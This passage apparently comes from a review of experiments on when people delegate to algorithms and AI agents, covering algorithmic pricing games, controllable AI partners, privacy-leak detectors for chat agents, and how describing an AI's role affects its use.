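In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) studied delegation when a firm's profit depends on how its competitors respond to its prices. Each of the 300 participants, in Düsseldorf and Potsdam, ran an imaginary firm that competed with one other for 60 simulated customers, who would pay up to 4 for the product. In every round, both firms chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. The firm with the lower price won all the customers, and firms with equal prices shared them.

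If both firms charged 4, each earned 120 per round. A firm that cut its price to 3 earned 180 in that round but risked starting a price war. Participants played five games and met a new opponent in each. After every round the game had a 95 per cent chance of continuing, giving an expected length of 20 rounds.

One hundred participants always set their own prices. Another hundred could hand pricing to an algorithm at the start of each game, and that decision was binding until the game ended. The remaining hundred could ask for the algorithm's recommendations. If they did, its price was filled in on their screen, and they could override it in any round.

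The algorithm had learned its strategy in simulations. It charged 4 as long as the other firm did, dropped to 1 when the other firm undercut it, and returned to 4 once both firms had charged 1. Participants played practice rounds against it and saw how much its users had earned in an earlier experiment.

| | No algorithm available | Binding delegation | Recommendations with override |
|---|---|---|---|
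| Adopted the algorithm, game 1 | – | 70% | 86% |
| Adopted the algorithm, game 5 | – | 47% | 77% |
| Adopted the algorithm, all games | – | 53% | 83% |
| Average market price, game 1 | 2.52 | 3.16 | 2.09 |
| Average market price, game 5 | 3.12 | 2.72 | 2.22 |

In every game, more people adopted the algorithm when they could override it. Adoption fell in both groups, by about five percentage points per game under binding delegation and about two with an override. The lowest adoption rate in any game was 45 per cent, under binding delegation.

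But these percentages overstate how much more people delegated. Participants who adopted the binding algorithm gave it authority over their prices, while those who adopted the other version received advice they were free to ignore. Even someone who completely distrusted the algorithm might have wanted to see its recommendation, because their opponent could be looking at the same one.

Participants often overrode the algorithm. When it recommended a price of 4, they followed it between 50 and 79 per cent of the time, depending on the game. When they charged less than 4, their price was 2.2 lower on average, which undercut any opponent who followed the same advice. When the algorithm recommended 1, they charged more in 32 to 43 per cent of cases.

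Charging more than the algorithm recommended prolonged the price war, because the algorithm recommended 4 again only after both firms had charged 1 in the same round. Periods of low recommended prices would have lasted about one round if participants had mostly followed the advice, but they averaged 1.9 rounds. After the first such period in a game, participants followed the recommendation to return to 4 only 37 per cent of the time.

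All this lowered the firms' earnings. Each firm earned 120 per round when both had adopted a binding algorithm, compared with 69 when both had adopted one they could override. In the forecasting experiments, by contrast, being able to make changes improved people's results. The most likely reason for the difference is that each forecast was independent of the others and most people could change it only within limits. The pricing game had no such limits, and a single override could lower prices for several rounds.

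Whether the overrides were mistakes also depends on whether customers' interests count. The algorithm's strategy was collusive and earned high profits by keeping prices high for customers. With overrides, the average price in the last game was 2.22, well below the 3.12 that people reached without any algorithm.

Normann and colleagues think participants lost trust in particular recommendations when following them looked costly, even though they still accepted the algorithm in general. In a workplace, people may also override an algorithm to impress an employer. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) models this mathematically. Skilled workers often have good reason to disagree with an algorithm, so a less skilled worker can look skilled by disagreeing too, even when the algorithm is more likely to be right. The paper cites a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which 90 per cent of judges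 did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. Participants in the pricing experiment had no employer to impress, so this motive probably doesn't explain their behaviour.

A more specific explanation for the fall in binding delegation from 70 to 47 per cent is that some participants without the algorithm repeatedly undercut it. In 44 of the 127 markets where only one participant had adopted the binding algorithm, the other undercut it, charged 1 in the next round so that it would return to 4, and then undercut it again. This earned the undercutter 180 and 30 in alternate rounds, an average of 105, less than the 120 they could have earned by leaving the price at 4. Normann and colleagues attribute the tactic to a wish to beat the opponent.

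Participants who had adopted the algorithm and faced this tactic earned 21 per round, compared with 90 in markets where their opponent did not use it. They could do nothing about it until the next game. Some probably stopped delegating because of these low earnings, not because they wanted control more than before.

### Choosing how an AI partner behaves

In both the forecasting and the pricing experiments, control affected how well people did, which makes it hard to tell whether they valued control or its results. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) tried to separate the two in *Controllable Complementarity*, using a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Each of the 116 participants worked with an AI-controlled chef to cook, plate and deliver onion soup, and earned a bonus for each dish.

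McDonald and Gonzalez had trained the AI under many combinations of rewards, so that one program's behavior could vary with its settings. The settings could encourage or discourage delivering dishes and putting onions in the pot, or leave either at neutral. Participants played three rounds with each of three versions of the program. They chose the controllable partner's settings before each round. The fixed partner had random settings that they could see but not change, and the hidden partner had random settings that they could not see. Participants then chose a partner for a final round in the same kitchen.

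The underlying program was the same throughout, but scores varied, so McDonald and Gonzalez adjusted for score, kitchen layout and settings. After this adjustment, participants rated the controllable partner 1.55 steps more effective than the hidden one on a 21-step scale, and 1.39 steps more enjoyable. Each extra dish was associated with a rise of about 1.25 steps in both ratings, slightly less than the difference between the two partners. The analysis predicts that, in every kitchen layout, most people would choose the controllable partner for the final round.

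Participants found the fixed partner much more predictable than the hidden partner, but not reliably more effective or enjoyable. They found the controllable partner no more predictable than the fixed one, but rated it more effective and enjoyable. Seeing the settings seems to have helped people know what to expect, while choosing them made people like the partner more.

Control also raised people's expectations. When participants thought their partner was not following its settings, they rated it more harshly if they had chosen those settings themselves.

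In three of the five layouts, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although different settings would have scored at least as well. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for a predictable partner, since a chef with one main job is easier to work around. But participants had played only three rounds with the controllable partner in each layout, so some may not have known which settings scored best.

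The statistical adjustment also has a weakness. The score depends partly on the settings, and a participant who chose settings to suit their own habits may have had an easier round than someone with the same score and a random partner. Participants also could not hand over the cooking or do without the partner, so the experiment measures which partner people liked, which may differ from how much they would delegate.

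### A final say against better results

A conjoint experiment can separate control from results more cleanly, because the researcher assigns both to the options at random. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports three of these experiments, including the one at Radboud University mentioned earlier. Participants read about a human expert and an algorithm, either of which could make a decision for them. Each option either gave the participant the final say or did not, and promised either high or low benefits.

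This produced 16 combinations, and each participant saw one. Algorithms that gave participants the final say were as likely to come with high benefits as low ones, so the researchers could measure the effect of control by comparing everyone who was offered the final say with everyone who was not. They measured the effect of benefits in the same way. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

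Two of the experiments were about investment, with a promised return of 3 or 21 per cent. In one, people imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income, and in the other they had a real £1 to invest. The third was about an imaginary dating service whose matches were either 75 or 95 per cent accurate. The abstract gives a total of 841 participants, but the three samples in the paper add up to 631.

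The table shows how much of the variation in people's preferences each factor explained, adding together its effects for the expert and the algorithm.

| Decision | Explained by benefits | Explained by control |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary investment | 46% | 3% |
| Real £1 investment | 46% | Less than 1% |
| Imaginary dating service | 18% | 28% |

In the hypothetical investment, raising the algorithm's return from 3 to 21 per cent moved the average preference 2.4 points towards the algorithm, while giving users the final say moved it 0.5 points. For the dating service, better accuracy moved it 1.3 points and giving users the final say moved it 1.7. With real money, control had no reliable effect.

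These weights apply only to the benefits that the researchers offered. A return of 21 per cent is seven times one of 3 per cent, and few people would give up the difference for the right to approve a purchase. Control might have mattered more if the returns had been 9 and 10 per cent. In the real investment, however, the high return was worth only 18 pence more than the low one. The final say was also worth little there, because it only let people choose whether to buy or abort an investment that would last a few minutes at most.

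Investors in these experiments could not make the decision alone. Those with control could only veto it, much as a user might approve or refuse an agent's request to pass on sensitive data. Investors who rejected the algorithm got a human expert, whereas people who rejected the model in the forecasting experiments relied on their own judgement. That may be one reason control mattered less to investors than to forecasters.

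Participants showed no overall preference for the expert or the algorithm in either investment experiment, and a slight preference for the expert in the dating experiment. Schaap and colleagues cite other research that questions whether people are averse to algorithms by default, including Zehnle and colleagues' 2025 meta-analysis of resistance to AI.

### When someone else delegates the decision

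Wuttke and colleagues ran a British survey experiment about people who cannot opt out of the AI. The preregistered analysis covered 1,198 people, who each read three descriptions of government work, one each on tax, welfare and bail.

In some descriptions, officials did the work. In others, an AI handled routine tasks and made the service more efficient. The rest mentioned the same benefits but added one of three drawbacks: the government would come to depend on the AI and lose its own expertise, people would find it hard to challenge decisions, or nobody could see how the AI made its decisions.

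When the description mentioned only benefits, average trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71, and the sense of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. When the description included a drawback, trust fell below the level for human officials, and the sense of lost control rose to about 5.4. The choice of drawback made little difference. Between 66 and 71 per cent of people who read about a drawback wanted the state to use less AI.

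Participants who read about the drawbacks were told that officials would lose their expertise and come to depend on an AI. This comes close to stating the result the researchers were looking for, so it is not surprising if participants then agreed that people were losing control. It is more informative that perceived control fell even when the description contained only good news. No description had the government deal with a drawback, for example by guaranteeing an appeal to a human official, so the experiment can't show whether such a guarantee would restore people's sense of control.

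The questions were also about politics, asking whether the country was losing control over important government decisions and whether anonymous forces were deciding things that affected the respondent's life. Someone who uses an AI agent to book a flight might answer yes to both and still feel fully in charge of the agent. Unlike users, citizens also cannot override the AI themselves. A user can reject an agent's choice of hotel, but if an AI miscalculates someone's tax, an official has to correct it. Giving that official more control may do little for the taxpayer, who still has to persuade the official to use it.

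### Feelings, expected results and a way out

Most of these researchers assigned different degrees of control at random, so they can show that control changes people's choices, but it is harder to show why. People may feel better when they have some influence, expect better results because they can correct the AI's errors, or want a way out in case it performs badly.

The third forecasting experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues gives some support to the first explanation. In it, 818 people made ten forecasts using a model whose forecasts they could not change, could change by up to ten points, or could change freely. They then chose a method for ten more forecasts. Those who had been able to make changes were more satisfied with the process and more willing to use the model again, and limited changes satisfied them about as much as unlimited ones. But they also thought the model was more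 accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that satisfaction with the process may have improved people's view of the model. If so, feelings affect expectations, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

Permitting larger changes did not attract more people, as it should have if they wanted control only to improve their results. Expected results can still explain why control mattered so much more for dating than for investment. Most people know more than any matchmaker about whom they would like to meet, and a veto lets them use that knowledge. A veto over a share purchase is less useful because they know very little about what the share will do in the next minute. If control were valuable only for the feeling it gives, it should have mattered to the investors as well.

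People probably prefer forecasts they can change whether the forecasts come from a machine or a person. In a supplementary study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people also preferred the forecasts of an earlier, non-expert participant when they could change them. This agrees with the evidence that people delegate too little to humans as well as to AI.

The pricing experiment comes closest to testing how much people value being able to stop using an algorithm. Participants with an override could stop following the algorithm as soon as an opponent took advantage of it, while those who had delegated had to wait for the game to end. But the override also let participants change individual prices, so the experiment can't show which of these abilities they wanted. Researchers could find out by adding a group that can stop using the algorithm mid-game but can't change its prices. If about 80 per cent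 of that group adopted the algorithm, being able to stop would explain most of the override's appeal. If adoption stayed near 50 per cent, people would seem to want control over the prices themselves.

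## Experiments on privacy protection in agents that act for the user

An AI agent can usually do more for someone when it has more information about them, but it may also disclose any of that information. People want help that suits them but don't want to give away the information it requires, which researchers call the personalisation-privacy dilemma.

Designers can keep sensitive information from the agent, or they can give the agent access and let the user stop any message that reveals it. Zhang and colleagues tested these protections separately and together in an experiment where an agent spoke for its user in a group chat. Their design can show whether people who have one protection still value the other.

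### An agent in a group chat

The 450 participants, all in the United States, joined either a weekly work meeting with two colleagues, Mary and Sam, or a discussion of a family trip with an aunt and a cousin of the same names. Beforehand, they answered questions about themselves, including three about things they would not want the others to know, such as a doctor's appointment, a credit card debt or a weekend date. An agent built on a language model then wrote five messages in the participant's name. Mary and Sam were also AI agents and followed a script.

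The script gives the agent many chances to reveal too much. In the work meeting, Mary first asks whether anything fun or stressful is going on outside work, and Sam later asks whether the others are free for a workshop the next day.

The researchers divided participants evenly among nine conditions, which combined three kinds of personalisation with three levels of autonomy. With full personalisation, the agent could use everything the participant had written, including the secrets. With privacy-aware personalisation, it had the ordinary answers but not the secrets. With no personalisation, it did not tailor its messages to the participant.

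At the lowest level of autonomy, participants could edit each message and had to send it themselves. Under intermediate autonomy, which a later version of the paper calls "risk-contingent autonomy", the agent asked for confirmation only when a message seemed sensitive. Under full autonomy, the agent sent everything and participants could not intervene.

A detector used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to identify sensitive messages in two steps. The model first listed the facts in the user's data that the message's audience should not hear. It then judged whether the agent's message revealed any of them, even in part. For example, telling colleagues that the user would be on the phone to a girlfriend all day counted as a leak, but saying the user was free when they had a medical procedure did not. In all nine conditions, the detector showed a reminder whenever it found a leak. The conditions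 differed in what people could do in response.

### Two protections that do not add up

Participants then rated how willing they would be to use the agent for similar meetings, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The table gives the researchers' regression estimates for a reference participant, a man without a bachelor's degree.

| What the agent could use | User approves every message | Intermediate autonomy | Full autonomy |
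|---|---|---|---|
| All answers, including secrets | 3.92 | 4.60 | 3.79 |
| Answers without the secrets | 5.02 | 4.65 | 4.93 |
| No personalisation | 4.89 | 4.88 | 4.49 |

The regression's baseline is the condition at the top left, where the agent had all the data, the user approved every message, and the score was 3.92. Keeping the secrets from the agent adds 1.10 points, giving 5.02. Switching from approval of every message to intermediate autonomy adds 0.67, giving 4.60. If the two protections worked independently, people who had both would score 3.92 + 1.10 + 0.67, or about 5.70. They scored 4.65. The regression therefore includes an interaction of −1.05 points, which means that each protection added much less when the other was present.

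The gains from withholding the secrets and from having no personalisation are statistically significant. The gain from intermediate autonomy is not, because 0.67 is less than twice its standard error of 0.37. The interaction is only just significant, at 1.98 times its standard error, compared with the usual threshold of 1.96. With 50 people in each condition, the experiment could not have detected an interaction much smaller than one point.

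The level of autonomy on its own therefore made no reliable difference to willingness. But when the agent had the secrets, intermediate autonomy reduced privacy concern by 0.79 points and raised trust by 0.49 points on seven-point scales. Both effects were significant.

Taking away all control also had little effect. People whose agent had their secrets scored 3.92 if they approved every message and 3.79 if they could not stop any. In the forecasting experiments, by contrast, the right to make small changes raised use of a model by more than 20 percentage points. But the forecasters were choosing between a model and their own judgement, while participants in the group chat rated a single agent. Each participant saw only one level of control, so people under full autonomy had nothing to compare it with. Approving messages also takes effort, which may have offset some of its appeal.

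### What people saw when there was nothing to leak

The paper is unclear about what intermediate autonomy meant for the 100 people whose agent did not have the information they had marked as sensitive. Zhang and colleagues report that everyone under intermediate autonomy received at least one correct reminder, meaning one triggered by such information. But they also report that the agent had access to this information only under full personalisation. A false alarm could have led the agent to ask for confirmation, but the detector raised only three in the final sample, all in other conditions. If the reports about access and false alarms are right, the agent never asked any of the 100 to confirm anything.

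These participants would have watched the agent send five messages, just like people under full autonomy, though they may have known that it would ask if something sensitive came up. Their scores are still similar to those under full autonomy. When the agent had the ordinary answers, the scores were 4.65 under intermediate autonomy and 4.93 under full autonomy. When it had no personalisation, they were 4.88 and 4.49, respectively. With groups of this size, differences of 0.3 or 0.4 could easily be chance.

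This changes what the interaction means, because once the researchers had removed the secrets, the confirmation step had no secrets left to catch. People who had both protections therefore saw only one of them working. The privacy-aware agent kept every secret because participants had listed them in advance. A real agent has to work out what its user would want to hide and will sometimes get it wrong, so people might value a confirmation step as well as the filter. The experiment didn't test a confirmation step with a filter that makes mistakes.

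The same problem affects another of the paper's main findings, that intermediate autonomy weakens the effect of personalisation on privacy concern. When people approved every message, their concern was 2.19 with no personalisation and 4.26 with full personalisation, a gap of about two points. Under intermediate autonomy the figures were 3.22 and 3.47, a gap of only a quarter of a point. But more than half of this change came from the higher concern among people with no personalisation, who had given up approving every message and saw no benefit in return. Only the fall from 4.26 to 3.47 is evidence that confirmation requests reassured anyone.

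### Control and usefulness as explanations

Zhang and colleagues used mediation analysis to find out why the conditions affected people's ratings. This method estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable. They tested three variables: whether people thought the messages contained sensitive information, how much control they felt they had over their data, and how useful they found the agent.

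When people approved every message, those whose agent lacked the secrets felt more in control, and people who felt more in control were more willing to use the agent. This sense of control contributed an estimated 0.44 points of willingness, compared with only 0.15 to 0.21 under intermediate autonomy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that confirmation requests made people feel in control even when the agent knew their secrets, so withholding the secrets added little to that feeling. Perceived usefulness contributed more, at 1.29 points when people approved every message and about one point at the other two levels of autonomy.

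These sizes are doubtful, because the contributions of the three variables and any remaining direct effect should add up to the total effect. For privacy concern they nearly do, with a sum of −2.01 and a total of −2.07 when there is no personalisation. For willingness, however, the sum is 2.09 and the total is 0.97. The contribution of perceived sensitivity also has the wrong sign, since it implies that people like an agent less when they notice fewer leaks. The pattern for control is more credible, because it reappeared when the researchers excluded everyone who had experienced a detector error. In that analysis, control contributed about 0.27 points when people approved every message and roughly nothing under intermediate autonomy. Even so, as in the posture-sensor experiment, some people may have felt more in control because they liked the product.

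Zhang and colleagues also report that people felt more in control under intermediate autonomy than when they approved every message, even though they had less direct control. This finding applies only to agents that had the users' secrets. The two groups that approved every message from an agent without secrets were the most likely to feel in control, at 86 per cent. People whose agent had their secrets and full autonomy were the least likely, at 42 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests for approval tire people and shift responsibility onto them, but five messages seem too few to tire anyone. Perhaps an agent that stops on its own before revealing something looks more careful than one that drafts the same sentence and leaves the user to deal with it.

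### How well the detector worked

Two of the researchers checked all 2,250 messages by hand. The detector had caught 316 of the 377 messages that revealed a secret, or 84 per cent. It had wrongly flagged only three others, so participants saw very few unnecessary warnings.

Zhang and colleagues replaced 14 of the original participants because the detector had failed them, so the results reflect a somewhat better detector than the one the original participants experienced. Three of the 14 had received false alarms. For the other 11, the detector had missed a leak and never given a correct reminder, which could only happen to people whose agent had their secrets. If all 11 were in the intermediate group, which the check was mainly meant for, the detector failed completely for nearly a fifth of the original participants in that group whose agent had their secrets.

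Replacing these participants did not remove every error. Of the 50 people in the final sample who had full personalisation and intermediate autonomy, 21 had at least one leak that the detector missed. Across all levels of autonomy, people with a missed leak trusted the agent 0.58 points less than people whose leaks the detector caught. They were also 0.61 points less willing to use it, though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers did not choose who would experience an error, so people with missed leaks may have differed in other ways. For instance, their secrets may have been harder to recognise.

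When the researchers excluded everyone affected by an error, the gain in willingness from intermediate autonomy rose from 0.67 to 1.05 points and became significant. The finding that autonomy alone makes no difference may therefore apply only to detectors as unreliable as this one. However, the exclusions removed 58 of the 150 people whose agent had their secrets, so the difference among those who remain may not be due to autonomy alone.

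Newer models missed fewer leaks than the original detector when given the same messages, but they raised more false alarms. GPT-5.5 missed seven leaks and raised 106 false alarms, Claude Opus 4.8 missed 19 and raised 27, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller model that anyone can download, missed 16 and raised 42. Nobody yet knows how people would react to so many unnecessary requests, because the original detector made almost none. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model like DeepSeek V4 Flash might run on the user's own device, so the user would not have to send secrets to one company to stop an agent from sharing them with someone else.

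### What personal data added

Personal data did little to improve the agent. Among people who approved every message, willingness was 5.02 when the agent had their ordinary answers and 4.89 when it had no personalisation. Across all levels of autonomy, 89 per cent of people with privacy-aware personalisation found the agent useful, compared with 86 per cent of those with none and 81 per cent of those whose agent had their secrets. Because participants lost little by withholding information, the experiment hardly tested the personalisation-privacy dilemma.

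One reason is that five short chat replies don't require much knowledge. The script also prevented a mistake that withholding information from an agent can cause. When Sam proposes a workshop for the next day, an agent that doesn't know about the user's doctor's appointment may well accept. In the script, Mary then says she is busy, so the group has to find another time. In real use, an agent might have booked the workshop at the same time as the appointment.

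Many tasks depend on information that the user wants to keep private. For example, an agent has to know about the traveller's hospital appointment to choose the right flight to Lisbon, even if the traveller wants to hide the appointment from the dinner hosts. Withholding such information from the agent makes it worse at these tasks, so checking its outgoing messages is likely to be more useful.

Withholding the secrets may also have a larger benefit here than it would in a commercial product. The agent had instructions to use relevant information about the user but none about discretion, and when it had the secrets, about half of its messages revealed one. The 1.10-point gain therefore measures how much people prefer a discreet agent to a very indiscreet one. Even so, more than a third of the people with the indiscreet agent did not notice that it had revealed anything sensitive.

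### Whether people set stricter limits for an agent

Zhang and colleagues asked participants to name their secrets, which treats each piece of information as either private or not. But people often share only part of a story. They may tell a friend that someone they know is having a hard time without giving the name or the reason. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied which details people share and which they withhold, and whether this changes when an AI agent sends the message.

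They used 60 scenarios from PrivacyLens, a collection of situations where sharing information would break ordinary privacy norms. In one, a person messages a friend about the new daily routine of a mutual friend who has survived violence from a partner. For each scenario, a language model wrote nine versions of the message, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identification. The vaguest mentioned only that a friend was settling into a healthier routine. The most revealing named Emily, the park where she jogged each morning and the support group she had attended, and said that she had started therapy.

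The 169 participants each judged about ten scenarios and marked every version as acceptable or not. Half imagined that a person was sending the message, and the rest imagined that the sender's AI assistant was sending it automatically. They also took the role of the sender, the recipient or the person the message was about. In 72 per cent of the 1,650 resulting sets of judgements, the participant accepted some versions and rejected others, so a simple rule to share or not to share would usually have been wrong.

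People did not reject more messages overall when an agent sent them. The estimated effect was close to zero for messages about someone else. For messages about the sender, it was in the direction of stricter limits but narrowly missed statistical significance.

However, being named mattered much more when an agent was involved. When an agent sent the message, recipients' acceptance of versions that gave a name was 28 to 30 percentage points lower if the information was about the sender and 13 to 15 points lower if it was about another person. Senders sharing their own information were about 24 points less willing to let an agent name them, except in the most detailed version, where the drop was not significant. Recipients were about 15 points more willing to receive detailed messages about an unnamed third person from an agent than from a human. The people the messages were about showed no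 reliable change.

Guo and colleagues found these shifts in an exploratory analysis that compared averages across scenarios. Because the same people rated many of the scenarios, a few unusually strict participants could have moved the averages in all of them, and the tests probably overstate how certain the shifts are. The main analysis accounted for differences between participants and also found that names mattered more with an agent, so the general pattern is better supported than the individual figures.

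Privacy may not be the only reason names made a difference. The named version of a message about the sender could begin with "Jane here" and continue in the first person. If an agent writes this, it is pretending to be Jane, and people may object to the pretence. This would help explain why names made more difference in messages about the sender than in messages about other people, where the agent was not impersonating anyone. Names still had an effect in those other messages, so impersonation cannot explain all of it.

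When passing on news about a third person, an agent could follow the preference for anonymity fairly easily by leaving out the name. It could do much less in the group chat, where everyone knew whom it was speaking for.

The study also shows how hard it would be to build the perfect filter that Zhang and colleagues assumed. Two people who judged the same scenario in the same role and condition agreed on only 59 per cent of the versions, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. One person's judgements in two different scenarios matched 64 per cent of the time, so what someone shared before is a weak guide to what they would share now. General attitudes also predicted little. People with a high need for privacy were less tolerant of names but not of detail, and people who liked AI were not reliably more comfortable with messages from an agent.

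### Who processes the data

Studying the worry about what a provider learns requires a different kind of experiment, because people can have this worry even if no data leaks. In *The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions*, Rosenberger, Kuhlemann and colleagues (2025) showed 240 people a mock-up of a sleep app that would give advice based on personal data. For some participants, a human expert would analyse the data. Others read about a transparent AI, illustrated with a decision tree whose steps a person could follow, or an opaque AI, illustrated with a neural network.

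Participants rated their willingness to share 14 items, ranging from basic facts about themselves to their sex lives. The average was 5.85 out of 7 for the human expert, 5.82 for the transparent AI and 6.02 for the opaque AI. None of these differences was significant, even though participants rated the opaque AI's transparency at 3.92 out of 7 and the other two above 5.

Trust in AI mattered more. Among people assigned to the transparent AI, each additional point of trust was associated with 0.45 points more willingness to share, compared with 0.20 for the opaque AI and no increase for the human expert. Rosenberger and colleagues measured trust after people had read the description, so a reassuring description could have raised both trust and willingness to share. As in the posture-sensor experiment, general concern about privacy had no detectable effect in any group.

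Agreeing to share had no consequences for participants in this experiment, because the app did not exist and nobody handed over any data. Most people were so willing to share that their scores had little room to rise. The study can rule out a large preference for human experts, but it could have missed a difference of a few tenths of a point. Its privacy question was also much broader than the one in the group-chat experiment. Rosenberger and colleagues asked how people felt about online companies in general, whereas Zhang and colleagues asked how concerned people were about an agent they had just watched speak for them. Someone may have strong views about data collection, ignore them when an app offers better sleep, and still be upset when an agent tells an aunt about their debts.

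### Known and unknown odds of a leak

The sleep app's users had no reason to expect a leak, but *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) made the possibility explicit. In the study, 610 people chose between a standard basket of products and one personalised by an AI. To get the personalised basket, they had to share data that might leak to pricing algorithms, which could use it against them as customers.

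Among participants who knew that the chance of a leak was 30 per cent, the threat to privacy made no difference to how many chose personalisation. Other participants did not know the odds. Erlei and colleagues conclude that this ambiguity about leaks, and not only a preference for privacy, leads people to avoid personalised AI. The threat of a leak did not change how people later bargained with algorithms.

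Most people would probably call a product with a 30 per cent chance of a leak unsafe, yet stating the figure was apparently enough to keep the threat from putting people off. A company could therefore attract users by publishing its agent's error rate without improving it. An agent that hardly ever leaks may also lose users because nobody has told them so. Users of real agents almost never have a reliable estimate of how often their agent reveals something it shouldn't. The participants in the group chat did not know the odds either, but they could judge the agent by what they saw it write.

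Ambiguity could also make someone refuse to give an agent their data even if they care little about privacy, much as the quiz participants might have avoided a partner they knew little about. Researchers whose survey recorded only the refusal would count it as a privacy concern.

### Agents that manage privacy

People may judge an agent differently when its job is to protect their privacy. Xu and Li (2026) studied how agents might help people manage the traces they leave across many apps and websites. In *Vision*, a talk about the research, Xu (2026) explains that their interviews revealed nine challenges, which people dealt with by hand and without a system because no tool covered all their accounts.

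Participants also ranked ideas for agents that could help. The three most popular ideas all dealt with information people had already shared and gave the agent half or full autonomy. Participants trusted the AI's accuracy more than their own efforts.

These were ideas rather than working products, so the ranking shows only what people think they would like. It is still a useful contrast with the group chat. Someone who joins a five-message conversation can easily approve every message, but few people would want to approve the removal of every old post, account and photograph. The agent would also be dealing with information already public or held by a company, so a failure to remove something would leave the user no worse off, but a wrong deletion would be harder to correct.

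However, the agent would need access to all of a person's accounts to do this work. It might reduce what strangers can find out about its user, but its provider could learn more than any single website had known.

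## Experiments on how the AI's role is described

Role framing is the choice of how to describe an AI's role. The company behind the agent that books the trip to Lisbon could call it a tool, a travel expert, a partner or the traveller's digital twin without changing how it works. The effects of role framing are hard to isolate because most role words describe several things at once. "Personal assistant", for example, suggests that the AI ranks below its user, that it acts as well as advises, and that it is separate from the person it serves.

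### Four parts of a role

The table separates four parts of a role and shows how researchers have studied each.

| Part of the role | Possible descriptions | Random assignment | Correlation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | Servant, equal partner, superior | Servant or partner, tool or teammate; mostly ratings and intentions | Surveys and chat records of how users already treat AI |
| Function | Adviser or actor | Several experiments, mostly with imagined tasks | – |
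| Expertise | Specialist or generalist | A few experiments, for example on chatbots' job titles | Users' beliefs about how clever AI is |
| Identity | Separate assistant or stand-in for the user | No direct comparison of the two labels | Little evidence |

The five user roles, from operator to observer, describe only what the user does, so an approver may still think of the agent as either a servant or an expert.

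Random assignment matters because people's ideas about AI reflect their experience with it. Someone may call an AI a partner because it has worked well for them. If such people also delegate more, that doesn't show that describing an AI as a partner would lead others to delegate more.

### Servants, partners and superiors

Most regular users seem to rank the AI below themselves. *Servant by default?* (2023) analysed how 729 frequent users of conversational AI, such as Amazon's Alexa, saw their relationship with it. They saw it more as a master-assistant relationship or an exchange than as companionship. But companies often market these products as assistants, and the survey can't show whether the marketing shaped users' views.

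*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, describes some users who put themselves below the AI. They called it "Master", asked its permission and deferred to it about relationships and money. Some did this once and others in more than 100 exchanges. Users who treated the AI as an authority most often saw it as an expert, mentor or adviser. Some of the "Master" conversations were role play, so the language did not always mean that the user had handed over a real decision. These users also chose their own roles, and people who already wanted to be told what to do may have been drawn to such language.

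Most experiments that present AI as a servant or a partner come from marketing. Three of them, with 960 participants in total, varied both this role and how autonomous the AI product was. People rated a highly autonomous product more favourably when it was presented as a servant, and a less autonomous one more favourably when it was presented as a partner. Perhaps calling a highly autonomous AI a servant reassures people that they are still in charge. The closest evidence on AI presented as a superior comes from four studies of virtual assistants, in which submissive language improved people's attitudes and intentions compared with dominant language. However, tone is only a rough substitute for rank, because an assistant that speaks deferentially can still have a great deal of power.

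Companies such as Google and Asana have introduced AI "teammates", and the label has become common at work. Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, tested the label in two experiments and compared the results with a survey. In the survey, 751 employees who used AI at least once a week rated how much they saw it as a teammate, a support or a tool. Employees who saw it more as a teammate tended to credit it with more of a mind, and those who did also found it more useful and trusted it more.

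Telling people that an AI is a teammate worked less well. In one experiment, 505 American students imagined that a new AI, described as either a tool or a teammate, was joining their team. Students who read "teammate" credited the AI with more agency, meaning the ability to reason and pursue goals, and this raised their intention to interact with it by 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. Apart from this effect through agency, the label lowered intention by 0.35 points. It had the same two opposing effects on perceived usefulness and ease of interaction, and its overall effect was not significant on two of the three measures. Harris-Watson and colleagues suggest that "teammate" may make people worry about their jobs.

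In the other experiment, 485 students read about a human or AI newcomer described as a "teammate" or a "support". The label did not affect how much agency they saw in a human. They rated the AI's agency slightly higher when it was called a teammate (4.68 versus 4.35), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both experiments excluded nearly half of the original participants, mostly or entirely for failing attention and comprehension checks. The results therefore describe careful readers, and a label in a product menu may have even less effect on people who hardly notice it.

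A longer message can change what people believe about AI. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) assigned 470 American adults to watch a video of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. People who saw the companion video were more inclined to think that language models have mental capacities such as intentions and memory. A second experiment with 604 people, nine months later, replicated this result. Participants in that experiment also looked up facts with the help of a model's answers, and those who had seen the machine video relied less on answers that contradicted themselves.

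The word "machine" may not have caused that effect on reliance, because the machine video also explained how a model generates text, which could have made viewers more critical. The model in the experiment also only gave advice, and nobody let it act. The experiments on rank therefore show that descriptions can change what people think of an AI, but they provide very little evidence about whether people would let it make a decision.

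### From adviser to actor

The experiments on function have found larger effects. Frank and Otterbring (2023), in *Autonomy, Power and the Special Case of Scarcity*, asked 710 people from representative US and British samples to imagine buying a digital camera with an AI's help. For half of them, the AI would say when the potential savings were highest, and for the rest, it would buy the camera itself at that moment. Average intention to use the AI was 4.85 out of 7 when it notified people and 3.70 when it made the purchase. The gap was almost the same in both countries.

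In another experiment, with 392 Americans, the gap was 1.32 points after adjusting for personality, knowledge of AI and several other factors. People who used AI assistants more often were more willing to use either version, but the gap was no smaller among them. In an earlier test, 190 people rated both versions of an AI that would help them buy a television. They gave 4.75 to the version that notified them and 2.56 to the version that made the purchase. The gap may have been larger because of the product, or because people object more to losing the final say when they can see the alternative.

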